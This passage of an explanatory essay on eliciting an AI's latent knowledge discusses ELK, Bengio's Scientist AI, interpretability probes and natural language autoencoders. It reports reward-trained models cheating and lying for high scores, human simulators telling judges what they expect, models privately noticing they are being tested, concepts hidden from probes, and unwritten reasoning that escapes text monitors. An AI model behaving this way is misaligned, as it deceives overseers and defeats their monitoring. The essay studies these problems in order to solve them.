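The third assumption offers more hope, because real training favours some solutions over others. Networks have inductive biases, and these might favour the direct translator. The predictor already represents what is happening in the vault, so the translator only has to put this into words, whereas the simulator also needs a model of how people reason. But a language model has already been trained extensively to predict what people would say, and translation becomes harder as the AI's concepts move further from human ones. Even when natural latents guarantee that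 a translation exists, training may not find it.

An inductive bias helps only if the developers know whether it favours honesty, because the theorem defines indifference in terms of what they know. To find out, they could train many networks on problems whose answers they secretly know and count how many turn out honest. The theorem rules out only certainty, so it allows a method that produces an honest agent 99% of the time. But the developers would have to assume that the rate stays the same on problems where nobody has the answers, and the AI's behaviour on the test problems can't confirm that.

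Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current methods of training on rewards produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes lead to cleverer cheating, and Christiano thinks none of the proposed remedies is dependable yet. A human simulator, however, could arise without aiming for high scores, simply because it fits the training data.

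The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers use the same variables and agree on what each question refers to. An AI with the Copy model has no variable for a switch, so if a judge asks it whether the switch is up, the definition of honesty doesn't specify an answer. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They compare it to a case in which aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program. People might quickly recognise which parts of the program correspond to tables and diamonds, but nobody has a general account of how they would know they were right.

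### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system called Scientist AI that would only try to understand the world, with no goals of its own. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compares it to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, is trying to build Scientist AI.

The developers would first rewrite the training data, which Bengio calls truthification. They would enter a proved theorem X as "X is true", but a tweet or a claim in a scientific paper as "someone wrote X". The AI would then learn to estimate the probability of any statement of either kind, given all the data. Users could ask it whether X is true, rather than what a person would write about X. Only a small share of the data would be labelled "true", so training would also make the AI consider "X is true" as a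 possible explanation of why someone wrote X. Bengio expects the AI to generalise from statements with known answers to statements about things nobody has observed, much as language models already handle new sentences.

Bengio says that this doesn't fully solve ELK. The AI would classify statements as true, false or unknown, and it might answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. But Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident "true" and "false" answers. This might be enough for safety. Future harm is uncertain, so a user would ask whether the probability of harm is below some limit, which has a definite answer. The user would go ahead only if the AI confidently answered that it is.

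Separating what is true from what people write is a clear improvement on training a model to imitate text, but Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. People can attach the label "true" only to things they have established. An AI that reads the label as "this is the case" and one that reads it as "careful people would be certain of this" will agree about all of those things. But careful people can also be certain and wrong, for instance when they watch a convincing video of a fake diamond, and an AI with the second reading would then confidently give a false answer. That is worse than Bengio's worst case, an AI that never goes beyond what people could deduce, which would be harmless.

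A system that handled probabilities well would have a partial defence. The labels fit both readings equally, so they don't change the odds between them. If the AI started with equal confidence in each reading, it would give "the diamond is in the vault" a probability of about 1/2 and answer "unknown", which is what Bengio wants. If it started 99% confident in the second reading, it would answer "true". The guarantee depends on the AI's starting assumptions about what "true" means, and on how well a network can approximate the ideal calculation.

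When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio raised a related concern that the AI's latent variables might drift in meaning from the words that describe them. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out, and suggests testing whether the AI uses words as an ordinary language model would. Such tests should detect large changes in meaning, but they would probably miss the second reading of "true" because it matches ordinary usage in nearly every case people can check.

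### Reading beliefs from internal activity

The impossibility theorem covers feedback on an AI's answers, but developers can also look inside the network, which probably contains the information they need. To continue a story about Sally and her marble, a language model has to track both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

A linear probe might find this information, but Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that how well a probe works depends on the contexts researchers used to fit it. A network may represent cats as pets in one way and cats as a metaphor in another, and a probe fitted to the first could miss the second. A probe for truth also needs examples whose truth people already know, so it could detect "people would believe this" instead. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide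 feedback in training, but this could make them stop working. If training penalises a network whenever a probe detects some concept, the network may come to store the concept where the probe doesn't detect it.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, have tried to do without labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, *h*, into a short text. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activity as *ĥ*. Training reduces the average of

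‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between the two. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this roundabout method: nobody knows what thoughts the activity encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly and instead count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

Even when the reconstruction is accurate, a description may not mean what it appears to mean, since two networks could in principle develop a private code. The researchers try to prevent this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then discouraging large departures from that style. The descriptions are readable but contain invented details. For example, when a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and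 a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

An experiment with a rhyme provides stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference between them to the model's own activity. This worked only about half the time, but "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the description had captured something the model used.

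A model's beliefs are harder to confirm because they can't be observed. When the team used the method to look for cases where Claude represented that it was being tested but didn't say so, they had no true answers to compare the results with. Instead, they checked whether the results varied as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

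These checks support the method, but they don't fully rule out the ambiguity that affects the reporter in the vault. The activity also carries information about the text the model is reading, so a system that describes the activity might detect that the text looks like a test whether or not the model has drawn that conclusion. Its results would vary in the same way in either case. Changing the activity and observing what the model does next, as in the rhyme experiment, would help distinguish the two.

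*Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports preliminary work on a refined method that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what matters. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

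### What an honest answer is worth

All these methods try to match an AI's reports to what is true according to its own model. Honesty therefore requires theory-internal truth. This works well as a test of a report, though not of a world-model, because almost any model is true according to itself. Suppose an AI's model contains a goblin that controls the lamps. The AI is honest if it reports the goblin and dishonest if it reports a switch because the judge expects one, even if the box does contain a switch.

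In that last case the dishonest answer is the true one, but the judge learns nothing from it. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that a box contains a switch, and that the AI's model is right about 90% of such boxes, whether or not they contain one. If an honest AI says "yes", the probability of a switch rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%,

and if it says "no", the probability falls to about 14%. An AI that repeats the judge's best guess will say "yes" whatever is in the box, so the judge should remain 60% sure.

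The figure of 90% depends on how accurate the AI's model is, not just on its honesty. If the model were right about only half of the boxes, the AI's honest answers would be no more accurate than a coin toss. An AI that had learned the judge's mistakes would honestly confirm them. To find out how accurate the model is, the judge has to open some of the boxes and count how often the AI was right. Those boxes have to be similar enough to the sealed ones for the count to apply to them.
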